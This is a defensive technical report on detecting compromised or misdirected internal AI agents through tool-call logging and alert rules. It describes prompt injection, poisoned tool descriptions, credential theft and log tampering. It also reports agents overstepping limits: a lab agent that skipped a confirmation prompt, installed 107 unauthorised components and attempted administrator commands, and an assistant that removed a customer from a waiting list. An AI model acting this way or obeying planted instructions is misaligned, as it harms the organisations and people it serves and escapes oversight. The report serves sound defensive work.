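# Detecting Privileged Tool Calls by Internal AI Agents as Signs of Compromise

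## Internal agents, privileged tool calls and signs of compromise

An internal agent is an AI model that an organisation runs inside its own systems. It acts through tools, using credentials the organisation gave it. Companies use internal agents to sort support tickets, extract data from customers' documents and answer engineers' questions about production databases. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, contrasts agents with ordinary generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. An agent plans and takes actions without needing a person to step in.

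An internal agent may hold a database password, a cloud access token or the right to change other people's accounts. When something done under its name looks harmful, the security team often has to investigate from a record of the agent's tool calls, because there is no malicious program to examine. The team must work out whether an outsider has taken control of the agent, the agent has strayed from its task on its own, or nothing is wrong.

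### How an agent acts

An agent's model cannot run anything itself. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the usual loop. A developer's application sends the model a task and a list of tools, with a specification of the inputs each tool accepts. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and either requests another operation or finishes.

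A tool call is a request to run a named function, command or service with given arguments. A session consists of all the calls an agent makes to carry out one assigned task.

The application runs each call under an identity, typically a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The database receives that identity and the query, but no information about the model, its task or what it had just been reading.

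Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools. The agent's application, called the host, contains a client that sends tool calls to the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. Whoever runs a database server can therefore see a strange query but not the support ticket that prompted it. The protocol's release of 28 July 2026 also removed protocol-level sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the organisation's own software has to link separate calls to one task.

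### What makes a call privileged

A privileged tool call is one that reads secrets (passwords, keys, access tokens), changes identities or permissions, alters production systems or security settings, or accesses restricted data. This definition is based on what the call does because a tool's name is rarely enough to tell whether a call is privileged.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, includes a sample tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query and runs the query against a database. An agent can use it harmlessly to count last week's orders, but the call is privileged if it reads the table of customers' authentication tokens or makes an ordinary user an administrator. Similarly, a tool that reads files is harmless when an agent uses it to read a project's instructions, but it exposes a credential if the agent reads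 the private key in the next directory.

MCP's July 2026 version requires calls sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route and authorise them without opening the message body. A gateway that reads only the name can't tell the two cases apart, because the name is `execute_sql` in both. A server can also have chosen arguments copied into headers, but the sample tool copies the region and leaves the query, which determines whether the call is privileged, in the body. A tool's annotations, which are optional notes from its maker on how it behaves, don't settle whether a call is privileged either, because the specification requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

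### Four causes of a bad privileged call

If a log shows an agent's account reading a secret that its task did not require, any of four things may have happened, and each leaves different traces.

The best-known way to compromise an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. The model receives data and instructions as one stream of text and may act on the planted instructions. ASD gives the example of a phishing email that leads a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware.

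Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, written for the security vendor Trend Micro, describes a support agent that posted every authentication token in a production database to a public comment thread. The agent used its own service account and approved tools, and no alert fired. Park argues that conventional monitoring has nothing to flag because the audit log shows routine operations. This is true if the log records only the account, the tool and the outcome. A fuller log would show the agent receiving the ticket's text as a tool result, reading the token table and then writing to a public thread, all in a session whose task was to sort tickets. The sign of planted instructions is that the agent takes in outside content and its next calls stop serving the task. This sequence is harder to find when the agent keeps a memory between sessions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on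 agents, lists writable memory as a place where an attacker's influence can persist, so the planted text may be in a session that ended days earlier.

A tampered tool misleads the agent from another direction. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026), another vendor's account, has three versions of it:

- A tool that adds numbers carries a hidden instruction in its description, which makes the agent read a private key and pass it along in a spare text field. The sum still comes out right.
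- A metrics tool's description leads the agent to add an outsider's address to the blind-copy line whenever it sends a report, using a separate email tool that nobody has touched.
- A tool passes review, and weeks later its operator adds a step that sends data elsewhere.

The first two leave odd arguments, such as a key in a field that should hold a note, or an unfamiliar address on an internal report. They also leave a tool description containing instructions unrelated to the tool's job. Because many agents can share one server, the same oddity may appear in several of them at once. The late change can be much harder to detect. If the operator alters the server's code but not the description, the agent's calls look the same as before, and the evidence is in the server's outbound traffic.

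An intruder who steals an agent's credentials can use its account without involving the agent. Dehghantanha counts the access tokens and database passwords that an agent holds among the assets at risk, and treats over-broad tokens as a route from one system into others. The host records a model's request for every genuine tool call, so if the database shows activity on the agent's account and the host has no matching request, somebody else is probably using the account. An unfamiliar network address or client program would also suggest this. The comparison fails if the intruder controls the host too, since the intruder can then send calls through it or edit its records.

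The remaining cause involves no attacker. In August, ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got what they had asked for by means they had not explicitly approved, and the assistant could not undo the removal. ASD warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user intended, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The assistant was apparently working for a customer rather than the gym, so it was not strictly an internal agent, but internal agents can behave the same way. OpenAI's agents did so on a far larger scale in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

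In this case, the host's records match the target's logs, no planted text precedes the call, and the agent is still pursuing its assigned goal, so only its method looks wrong. A faulty instruction from an employee leaves much the same evidence, except that the fault is visible in the task itself.

An agent is compromised when an outsider controls its actions or credentials, through planted instructions, a tampered tool or theft. It is misdirected when, without such outside control, it pursues its task by means nobody authorised or follows a faulty instruction. Real incidents can involve both. In Park's example, once the tokens are on a public page, anyone who copies them can log in without the agent's help.

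### Why a valid login and a permitted action prove little

A login check identifies the account making a request, and a permission check determines whether that account is allowed to make it. Neither check shows why the request was made. In all four cases above, the credentials are genuine and the account may well be allowed to take the action.

Tighter permissions limit the damage a compromised agent can do, but a permitted call may still be either legitimate or a sign of compromise. Park points out that role-based access control, the standard practice of granting rights to roles, governs which tables an agent can open but not which rows it reads. Some databases can also restrict rows, but an agent that looks up customer records still needs access to them, and an attacker who steers the agent gains that access. Human approval would help more, and the Model Context Protocol specification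 recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. However, organisations deploy many agents so that nobody has to approve each step, which leaves whoever reads the logs to judge whether those agents' calls were legitimate.

*Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, in the trade publication IT Brew, cites practitioners who emphasise different things. Brian Golumbeck of the consultancy Optiv wants an agent stopped, or its request sent for a decision, as soon as it tries something outside its scope. This addresses forbidden calls but not permitted ones. Jon Baker of the security-testing firm AttackIQ concedes that an outside attacker working through an AI agent might not look very different from an organisation's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He would ask whether the resources are unusual for this agent, whether the operation makes sense for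 its role, and what happened before and after.

### Known bad things and suspicious behaviour

Security tools have traditionally searched for evidence very different from the kind Baker's questions address. *Indicator of Compromise*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an indicator of compromise as a technical trace suggesting that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. Familiar examples are the hash of a malicious file (a short value computed from the file's contents) and the network address of an attacker's server.

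*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) arranges the types of indicator in a pyramid by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom. A match on a good hash is almost never a mistake, but an attacker can avoid one by recompiling the program. Addresses and domain names take somewhat more effort to replace. The attacker's methods are at the top because they are the hardest to change, but they are also the most likely to resemble innocent activity. Methods are also hard to discover. In January 2023 one shared database of indicators, AlienVault, held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type and 631 entries for groups of methods.

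Attacks on agents force defenders to rely on indicators higher up this pyramid. A planted instruction is ordinary prose that the attacker can reword for each victim, and the program that carries out the theft is the organisation's own. Known bad addresses are still somewhat useful because the attacker may reuse a server to receive stolen data. But in Park's example, the data went to the company's own comment thread, which no list of hostile addresses would have included.

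For internal agents, an indicator of compromise is usually a pattern of behaviour whose meaning depends on context. Paine and colleagues make the same point about remote-administration software, which is unremarkable when support staff use it in working hours but suspicious when someone else uses it at night. Every tool an agent holds is dual-use in the same way. Paine and colleagues suggest combining indicators as a partial remedy, since two weak signs that would each produce false alarms can justify more confidence when they appear together.

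### Counting hits and mistakes

Behavioural indicators will sometimes be wrong, so defenders need a way to state how often. An alert on a real compromise is a true positive, and an alert on harmless activity is a false positive. The invented counts below illustrate one detection rule applied to 1,000 sessions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised sessions | 80 (true positives) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
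| Harmless sessions | 45 (false positives) | 855 (correctly silent) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real compromises that set off an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that set one off, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real, 80 of 125, or 64%. People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of alerts are false; in this table 36% of them are. (Paine and colleagues use "precision" more loosely, for how specifically an indicator picks out an attack.)

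The figures also depend on whether the team counts calls or sessions. If a rule wrongly flags one harmless call in a thousand and the errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The team also has to decide in advance whether alerts on misdirected agents count as correct. If an agent deletes production data through a shortcut of its own, the alert is a false positive for a rule meant to find intruders, but a true positive for one meant to find agents doing damage. Two teams with the same rule and the same logs could report quite different precision for that reason alone.

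## What must be logged to see a privileged call

A privileged call can leave evidence in four places. The application running the agent can keep a trace of the session, and the tool server can log the requests it receives. The operating system can log programs and connections, and the system that holds the secret or permission can log which account used it. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs its coding agent Codex, observes that traditional security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and defenders have to work out why. The agent's own logs help explain why, but they are among the easiest for an agent to tamper with.

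### The agent's own trace

The trace can hold the task, the material the agent read and every tool call in order. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is a common way to collect a trace. It divides work into spans, each a timed record of one operation.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span called `execute_tool` for tool calls and recommends recording the tool's name and, where available, its description and an identifier for the call. Recording the arguments and the result is opt-in. A team that accepts the defaults will see that an agent called `execute_sql`, but not the query, so it can't tell whether the call was privileged.

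The standard fields for a tool call also omit the account the tool ran under. The conversation identifier is a field on model request spans, and developers may copy it onto other spans. They should do so, because otherwise an analyst who finds a suspicious call has to reconstruct its session from the surrounding trace.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* sends readers to a separate repository for generative AI. The move took place in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. Field names already differ between products. The logging vendor Axiom uses `gen_ai.tool.arguments` in its guide *Manual instrumentation*, where OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`. A detection rule that looks for one name will miss records that use the other, without producing an error.

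Gaps in coverage are just as easy to miss. Codex leaves telemetry off by default and keeps the setting in a file in the user's home folder, according to *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026). A second post, *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), reported in April that Codex emitted no telemetry when it ran as an MCP server. Teams also create a gap when they sample their traces to save money. If they keep one session in ten at random, they have a 90% chance of losing the session in which an agent read a secret.

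An agent that can write to its own configuration file could switch off logging for later sessions. OpenAI limits where Codex can write and provides administrator-enforced settings that users cannot override, but its published example puts the logging options in the ordinary configuration file. In the trace, the application's record of which calls the model requested is good evidence, but any reason the model gives for a call is only more model output.

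### The tool server's log

A tool server can log each request as it arrived, the operation it ran and the response it returned. This gives investigators a second copy of the call's arguments if the agent's trace is missing or someone has edited it. The server's log doesn't include the agent's task, the ticket or email that prompted the call, or anything the agent did without that server, such as running a shell command.

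An agent normally has no access to the log of a server on another machine, but a local server's log is more exposed. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of agents that employees run without approval, that a local MCP server runs with the user's own permissions. An agent with a shell under the same account may therefore be able to edit whatever the server writes. This setup is common. They cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

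If the server itself has been tampered with, its log is close to worthless, because an operator who adds a step that sends data elsewhere is unlikely to log that step.

### The host's process and network log

The machine's own log can record that extra step. On Windows, Microsoft's Sysmon logs new processes, network connections and, if an administrator enables it, the domain names each process looks up. It does this even if the agent's application reports nothing.

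MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, describes a case in which an attacker published a malicious package named `torchtriton`, the same name as a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out inside encrypted domain-name queries. If an agent had installed it, the agent's trace might have recorded only a routine install command, while the host's log could have recorded the new process and its unusual queries.

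The host's log rarely identifies the task, because encryption hides the contents of network connections and one process may serve many sessions. Some tools barely appear in the log because file edits and web requests can run inside the agent's own process without starting a new program. Canale and Soulis also found that an agent inside WSL 2, the Linux environment in Windows, was invisible from the host.

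An ordinary user account generally can't rewrite protected system logs, but an administrator can stop the logging service. Adding false entries is easier. Canale and Soulis warn that any process running as the user can write an event under their detector's name, so the central log system should accept scan findings only if they carry the operating system's identifier.

### The identity and cloud audit log

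The identity system logs sign-ins and the tokens it issues, while the cloud platform logs operations on secrets, permissions and production resources. An entry typically gives the account, the time, the source address and the outcome. These entries are the best evidence that a privileged call took effect, because the system that carried out the call wrote them. Some platforms log changes by default but don't log reads until the customer enables read logging. Until then, these logs would not show that a secret was read.

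The audit log does not record the model's task or what the agent did with the password afterwards. An agent with ordinary rights cannot alter the provider's entries, but one that administers the cloud account may be able to disable future logging or delete the storage that holds the organisation's copy. Any call that changes logging is therefore itself privileged and should trigger an alert.

### One secret read in four records

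Suppose an internal agent investigating a failed invoice export reads the production billing database's password. The host application labels the session S-204 and sends the label with each request. The details below are invented.

| Record | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | 14:02:07.1 | Session S-204; task "find out why the invoice export failed"; tool `get_secret`; argument `prod/billing-db`; result masked |
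| Tool server's log | 14:02:07.3 | S-204 requests `get_secret` for `prod/billing-db`; success |
| Host's log | 14:02:07.4 | On machine agents-03, the tool server's process connects to the secrets store |
| Cloud audit log | 14:02:07.6 | Account `svc-agents` reads `prod/billing-db` from agents-03; credential labelled S-204 |

The label directly connects three of the entries. The host's log has no field for the label, so the team matches that entry by machine, process and time. Together, the entries show that the model requested the read, the request went through the approved server, and the store released the password once. The team can then check the trace for what the agent read beforehand. A ticket with an instruction to fetch the password would suggest that someone planted the instruction. An error message about a rejected password would suggest that the agent was trying to diagnose the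 failure, perhaps without authorisation.

Now suppose the host application keeps the label in its own trace and does not pass it on. A second session, S-205, is sorting customers' emails on the same machine and reads the same password within the same second. The cloud log still shows that `svc-agents` read the password three times, and from which machine. The two sessions' traces record only two reads, so somebody may be using a stolen credential.

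But nobody can tell which read is the extra one, because clocks on separate systems can differ by more than the fractions of a second between these entries. If one of the emails contained planted instructions, the team also can't tie a particular read to that email's session, so it has to treat both sessions and the account as suspect. With the label in place, the extra read would either have no session or repeat one whose trace contains only one call.

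The host application should attach the session label, because a model following planted instructions might supply the label of another session. An intruder who controls the host could still forge the label, so it is safer for the identity system to issue a separate credential for each session and record the label itself.

### Who stood behind the call

All the agents on the machine in the example share one account, `svc-agents`. Organisations often set agents up this way. A Hacker News article contributed by the security vendor Wing Security describes company agents that run on shared service accounts, long-lived keys and broad permissions so that one agent can serve many people. In the article's illustration, a new marketing employee with limited access asks an agent to analyse customer churn. The agent returns sensitive customer details that the employee could not have opened directly,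 and the audit trail records the activity under the agent's identity.

The user's context is missing from the database, but the agent's trace may still contain the request, provided the organisation kept the trace and can match it to the query. The article's claim that the context is lost is therefore too strong. A shared credential at OpenAI was also involved in the July 2026 intrusion.

A delegated login, where the agent works under an employee's own account, creates the opposite confusion. The employee's permission limits apply, but the target system's log names the employee, who may not have been involved in the call. OpenAI addresses part of this by requiring Codex users to log in through the company's own workspace, which makes their agents' activity available in its compliance logs. Those logs identify use of Codex, but when Codex calls another system with the employee's credential,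 that system still records the employee's name.

| Credential the agent uses | What the target's log identifies |
|---|---|
| Shared service account | A group of agents |
| Employee's delegated login | An employee, who may not have acted |
| Separate identity for each agent | The agent, but not its task |
| Short-lived credential for each session | The agent and session, and the requester if the identity system records who asked |

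Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A token that expires after fifteen minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in a log the next day, though an intruder who controls the host can keep requesting new ones. Short-lived credentials also make the identity system's log essential, because that log links each token to the person whose request led to it.

The ATLAS catalogue's entry on telemetry logging (AML.M0024), as reproduced on the third-party site Prompt Risk DB, recommends logging an agent's identity, intermediate steps, decisions, data access and tool use, as well as installation commands. That is a sensible minimum, but the secret-read example also requires logging the session and the requester, which the entry doesn't mention.

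### Agents that nobody registered

All of this assumes that the organisation knows which of its programs are agents. Employees also install coding agents or write short scripts that call a model and run commands, and these act with the employee's privileges. Canale and Soulis built an open-source Windows detector for such software. It runs every hour and looks for six kinds of evidence:

- the program's identity, such as its install path or the vendor's signature
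- its running structure, including any shells it has started
- network connections to known model services
- installation records
- configuration, such as lists of MCP servers
- traces of past use

A commercial agent may leave all six. Canale and Soulis's home-made Python agent left two, a connection to a model provider and a shell. Neither is unusual on a developer's machine, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent. For any agent, one can build a "behavioural twin", the same script connected to an ordinary web service instead. A detector that does not check which service is contacted has to flag both or neither.

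The detector reports a probable agent with medium confidence if a process connects to a model service and has a shell among its child or grandchild processes. It reserves high confidence for firm identification, such as a verified vendor signature, an install path or a package name. A connection to an address that many unrelated services share gives only low confidence.

The test ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads five times on one workstation. A rule that flagged any interpreter with an encrypted web connection and a shell caught 9 of the agents but also flagged 4 harmless workloads, including all three twins. A search for known program names caught none of the agents. The combined detector caught all 12 in most runs and flagged no harmless workloads, for a precision and recall of 1.00.

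With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for each figure runs from 0.74 to 1.00. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, and two of the agents appeared in only three of five runs. The score excludes three agents that they ran separately to test known limits: one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds and the one inside WSL 2. The detector missed all three, and counting them would reduce recall to 12 of 15.

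Scans can also miss an agent because of timing. When Canale and Soulis scanned an agent that connected only intermittently, 15 of 40 scans found it. For providers behind shared IP addresses, the detector relies on the Windows DNS cache, where entries lasted between one and five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that holds one such connection open all day. Canale and Soulis suggest a continuous Sysmon rule that looks for a process that contacts a model service and then starts a shell, but they didn't test it.

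A detection of this kind shows that an agent is present, and perhaps that nobody approved it, but it is not evidence of compromise. The security team can use it to find which machines and accounts are missing the agent's trace.

### Tool results and the secrets inside them

An investigator looking for planted instructions needs the text the agent read, much of which arrives as tool results. Dehghantanha's survey lists tool outputs among the parts of an agent system that defenders must treat as untrusted. When an endpoint alert flags something Codex did, OpenAI's AI triage agent examines the original request, the approvals, the tool results and any network blocks, then passes its analysis to the security team. Logging call contents also measurably improves automated detection.

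In the secret-read example, however, the result is the password, and logging it in full would put a production credential in a store that many more people can search. A filter such as Canale and Soulis's detector can mask keys in known formats, access tokens and passwords embedded in web addresses, but a bare password has no distinctive format to match. It is safer to mask by source, so that the application always leaves what `get_secret` returns out of the log but keeps the text of tickets, emails and web pages.

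OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Analysts can then search calls without reading everyone's prompts, and the organisation can restrict who opens the content.

### Keeping the records intact, and for how long

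An attacker may try to cover their tracks in the logs, and Dehghantanha notes that an insider could disable logging in advance. The basic defence is to send each entry at once to a store that the agent's credentials cannot change. A hash chain then makes later edits visible. The store computes a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

`fingerprint(n) = hash(fingerprint(n−1) + entry(n))`

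If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute the chain, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place outside the store.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was false when the application wrote it, or that a call was never logged. Numbering the calls in each session exposes some missing entries, since a jump from 18 to 20 means one is missing. Canale and Soulis use a similar check, in which their detector writes a summary after every scan and a machine that sends none for more than a day needs attention.

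Longer retention helps investigators trace planted text that persisted in an agent's memory. If the organisation deletes tool results after seven days and the agent read the text nine days ago, investigators will see the bad call but not the text that caused it.

The same records let an employer monitor its staff. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their detector's hourly findings add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent, even though it never stores prompts or file contents. They advise organisations subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to assume that such a detector needs a formal impact assessment. In France, employers with at least fifty staff must also consult the works council before introducing employee monitoring. Full traces reveal far more, so the case for limiting them is stronger. One workable compromise is to keep the basic facts of each call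 for a long time, delete its contents sooner, and preserve both for any session under investigation.

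## Patterns of tool use that point to compromise

An organisation that records its agents' calls still has to decide which ones should raise an alert. A privileged call alone is weak evidence of compromise, so a useful rule also requires something unusual about the call, such as the task not needing it or the call coming from a network where the credential has never been used before.

Most of these patterns also appear when the intruder is human. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* discusses the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. Security vendors also watch for much the same things. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists attempts to take data out, excessive permission denials and suspicious token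 generation. Sysdig, which sells security software for cloud systems, lists attempts to open sensitive files, command-line options that weaken safeguards, and ways of keeping access. This agreement shows what vendors consider worth detecting, but not how well they detect it.

### Alerting on outcomes

A coding agent routinely starts shells, package installers and downloaders, each of which may start further programs. The operating system records these as a process tree with the agent at its root. Rules written for ordinary servers produce many alerts on such a tree, and the quickest way to silence them is to exempt everything the agent starts.

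Elastic, whose research group is called Elastic Security Labs, argues against this in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion. There, a worker program that processed datasets executed code hidden in one of them, so the intruder's commands ran as the worker's own. An exemption for the worker's process tree would have covered the intruder too. Elastic recommends tuning out noisy mechanics, such as repeated package installs on a build machine, and always alerting on four outcomes, even when the parent program is an approved agent:

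- A data-processing worker or web service starts an interactive shell, a downloader or a decoder.
- A process collects credentials from environment variables, text searches or the folders where cloud tools keep them.
- Someone uses those credentials, which shows up as unusual logins, exploration, secret reads or remote commands.
- A newly created program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data or splitting it into chunks.

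The shell alert works much better for a dataset worker than for a coding agent. Sysdig points out in a second article that agents normally run shells, read files and open connections. Collecting and then using credentials is a better sign of compromise because fewer tasks require it.

Much of Elastic's advice concerns logs away from the agent's machine, where a stolen credential may turn up. One is the audit log of Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across many machines and groups the containers into pods. Elastic's list includes these events:

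- reading or listing secrets, especially many in quick succession
- `TokenRequest`, which issues a token for a service account
- `SelfSubjectRulesReview`, which returns what the caller is allowed to do
- creating a pod that is privileged or has access to the host machine's files

Elastic searches CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), for a first or unusual `GetCallerIdentity` call, bursts of exploration from new sources, a long-lived key used from a new address, and one token used from several addresses.

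Elastic, which sells the product that runs these rules, matched them to the intrusion afterwards using public accounts. It also replayed the attack with mock data to demonstrate its alert-correlation feature. Neither exercise provides a recall or false-positive rate. Elastic explicitly does not claim that the rules cover every sandbox variant the agent tried, or custom agent software built to evade them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several signals exposed the intrusion.

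The principle is sound even without those measurements, because a hijacked agent and an uncompromised one have the same process tree. Elastic (2026) has a rule that adds scrutiny to AI assistants instead of exempting them. When another Elastic alert concerns an AI assistant or a program it started directly, the rule raises a further alert with a risk score of 99 so that analysts look at it sooner.

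Teams can also apply rules to the tool calls themselves. Prempti, an experimental project from the makers of the detection tool Falco, does this for coding agents (CNCF, 2026).

The rules below are simplified. Each one needs a log that identifies the agent, and most also need its task.

### Reading or searching for secrets

The host's file log can record when a program opens a credential file, and a secrets store records each request it serves. The agent's trace shows what task the agent was working on.

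```
secret_read:
  alert if an agent reads a secret
    and its type of task is not on the list for that secret
  raise the priority if the session reads several secrets
    within a few minutes
```

The list takes work to maintain, but without it the rule relies on a guess about what is normal. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* has no such list. It alerts when a program with a known name, such as `claude` or `codex`, opens, creates or changes a file whose name marks it as sensitive, such as a browser's password database.

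Its query has several gaps that matter for internal agents. The description mentions SSH keys, but the list of file names doesn't include private keys, so the rule would miss the theft in CrowdStrike's number-adding example. It would also miss reads by a company's own agent running as `python`, or by `cat`, a common program for printing files, if an agent started it from a shell, because the program names don't match. On Linux, the rule gets only file-creation events, even in Elastic's version of 25 September 2026, so the secrets store's log is the better source for an agent on a Linux server.

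When an agent reads a password for a harmless reason, it is usually debugging. For example, it may open a configuration file that contains the password while investigating a failed connection. An attack becomes much more likely if the agent then searches other credential folders or uses the password on a system unrelated to its task. The best confirmation is text from an outsider in the trace that asks for the secret. Access to a planted decoy credential is less ambiguous than access to a real one because no task needs the decoy.

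An agent can sometimes leak a credential without first making a tool call to read it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a study of credential theft through agents, notes that keys and passwords may already be in the model's context, next to web pages and emails. The outgoing call is then the first evidence.

### Using a credential from a new place

An attacker who finds a cloud key may not know which account it belongs to. AWS's `GetCallerIdentity` call returns the account ID and requires no permissions, so it works even with a tightly restricted key. CloudTrail records the call, the account and the source address.

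```
new_origin:
  alert if a credential asks "who am I?" for the first time
    or appears from a network it has not used in the past 10 days
```

Elastic's *AWS STS GetCallerIdentity API Called for the First Time* covers the identity call, on the reasoning that a legitimate user should already know which account they are using. That reasoning is fair for people but less so for software, and Elastic warns of false positives from automation that relies on the call. The most common cause is probably a newly deployed script that checks its login before starting work.

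The rule leaves out assumed roles, the temporary identities that AWS issues to programs, because they make this call routinely. It therefore misses many well-run agents, because an agent that gets a short-lived credential for each session will usually appear in CloudTrail as an assumed role.

Elastic's *AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization* fills part of the gap. It covers roles attached to Amazon's virtual machines and alerts when one makes the identity call from a network operator it hasn't used in the past ten days. The query ignores networks belonging to Amazon and Google, which removes a lot of noise but would also hide someone using stolen credentials from a server rented on those networks. Neither rule covers an agent whose role isn't attached to a virtual machine. Its owners need their own version that keeps history by role, because every session would look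 new if the history were kept by session.

Network changes also cause false alarms. Elastic's notes on the virtual-machine rule mention new workloads, changed internet routes, updates to address databases and temporary credentials that developers have exported to their own machines. The credentials were probably stolen if the agent's host has no matching request and the address belongs to nobody in the organisation. Simultaneous use from two unrelated networks is nearly as strong evidence of theft.

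### Enlarging one's own privileges

Identity systems log role changes and new administrators, and the Kubernetes audit log records new pods with their settings. The rule has to check both the account that makes a change and the account that benefits, because an agent may use one credential to promote another.

```
privilege_gain:
  alert if (an agent grants a role, creates an administrator
            or starts a privileged container)
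        or (an agent's own account gains a role)
    unless an approved change request covers it
```

A privileged container can use the resources of the machine it runs on, so an intruder inside one may be able to take over that machine. Elastic's *Kubernetes Privileged Pod Created* alerts when Kubernetes allows one, unless the container image matches one of more than thirty exempted patterns for storage drivers, network components and security scanners. The long list of exemptions shows that normal infrastructure often needs this privilege. The most common harmless cause of an alert is routine deployment, and an approved change request is usually enough to confirm it.

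Some privilege events are rarer. Elastic's *Kubernetes Suspicious Assignment of Controller Service Account* alerts when a pod receives an account meant for Kubernetes' own control software, and Elastic expects very few false positives. Elastic's *Kubernetes API Request Impersonating Privileged Identity* can be triggered by a wider range of harmless activity, including the use of emergency administration tools and security scanners.

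A tool's name may not be enough for this rule, as with `execute_sql`. CrowdStrike's *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a `create_user` tool that appears to take only a name and an email address but also accepts an `admin` field.

An agent can also escalate without an attacker. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs a case from a university lab. The lead researcher had decided against installing a developer tool, and the agent had acknowledged this. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion, then said "continué", meaning "keep talking", which the agent treated as approval to install it.

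The agent's first install command stopped at a confirmation prompt. The agent repeated the command with an option that skipped the prompt, which installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the registry of its 17 original skills. It then installed a package system-wide, tried and failed to set up a login, and attempted an administrator command, which the system blocked. This lasted about twelve minutes, until the researcher noticed and told the agent to stop.

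A rule that looks for failed calls followed by more powerful attempts at the same goal would detect an agent escalating, but not the cause. Outside text arrived just before the agent went astray, as it would in an attack, but the text was a thread written for human developers and didn't ask anyone to install anything. To confirm that an outsider planted instructions, investigators have to read the text and find an instruction that the agent followed.

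The lab's monitoring also shows how much a review can miss. A second agent found and removed the machine-wide package about eighteen hours later, but nobody found the damaged registry or the 107 folders until a forensic review days afterwards.

### Creating lasting access

An intruder who expects to lose control of the agent may create another way in. CloudTrail and other identity logs record new accounts and keys. The host's log can record new scheduled jobs and changes to shell startup files, which run whenever someone opens a terminal.

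```
lasting_access:
  alert if an agent creates an account, key, scheduled job
        or startup entry that will outlive its session
    and its task did not ask for one
```

Elastic's rule for sensitive files also covers startup files such as `.bashrc`. Harmless changes to these files most commonly come from software installers, which often add a line so that a new command will work. Reading the added line is usually enough to tell whether the change is harmless. A line that adds a folder to the search path is ordinary, but one that downloads and runs a script from an unfamiliar address is strong evidence of an attack.

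Alerts on temporary credentials need more care. Elastic's *AWS STS GetSessionToken Usage* warns that legitimate automation, command-line users and administrative scripts constantly request session tokens, so alerting on every request would produce mostly false alarms. Elastic's *AWS First Occurrence of STS GetFederationToken Request by User* covers another kind of temporary credential, which can keep working after an administrator disables the key used to request it. This rule alerts only on a user's first request and classifies the event partly as persistence, the security term for keeping access.

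The team should check how any new credential is later used. If the agent's session ended on Monday and someone uses the key it created from an unknown network on Wednesday, that is strong evidence of compromise. But waiting for that evidence gives the intruder two days, so the team should ask the task's owner about the key on Monday.

### Outside text, private data, then a message out

A session becomes dangerous when the agent has read text that an outsider could have written, has access to private data, and can send information where outsiders can read it. The agent's trace is the main source of evidence for this, and investigators can check it against the tool server's logs and the network logs.

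```
read_then_send:
  mark the session "outside text" when the agent reads anything
    an outsider could have written
  mark it "private data" when the agent reads restricted data
  alert if a session with both marks sends anything
    to a place outsiders can read
```

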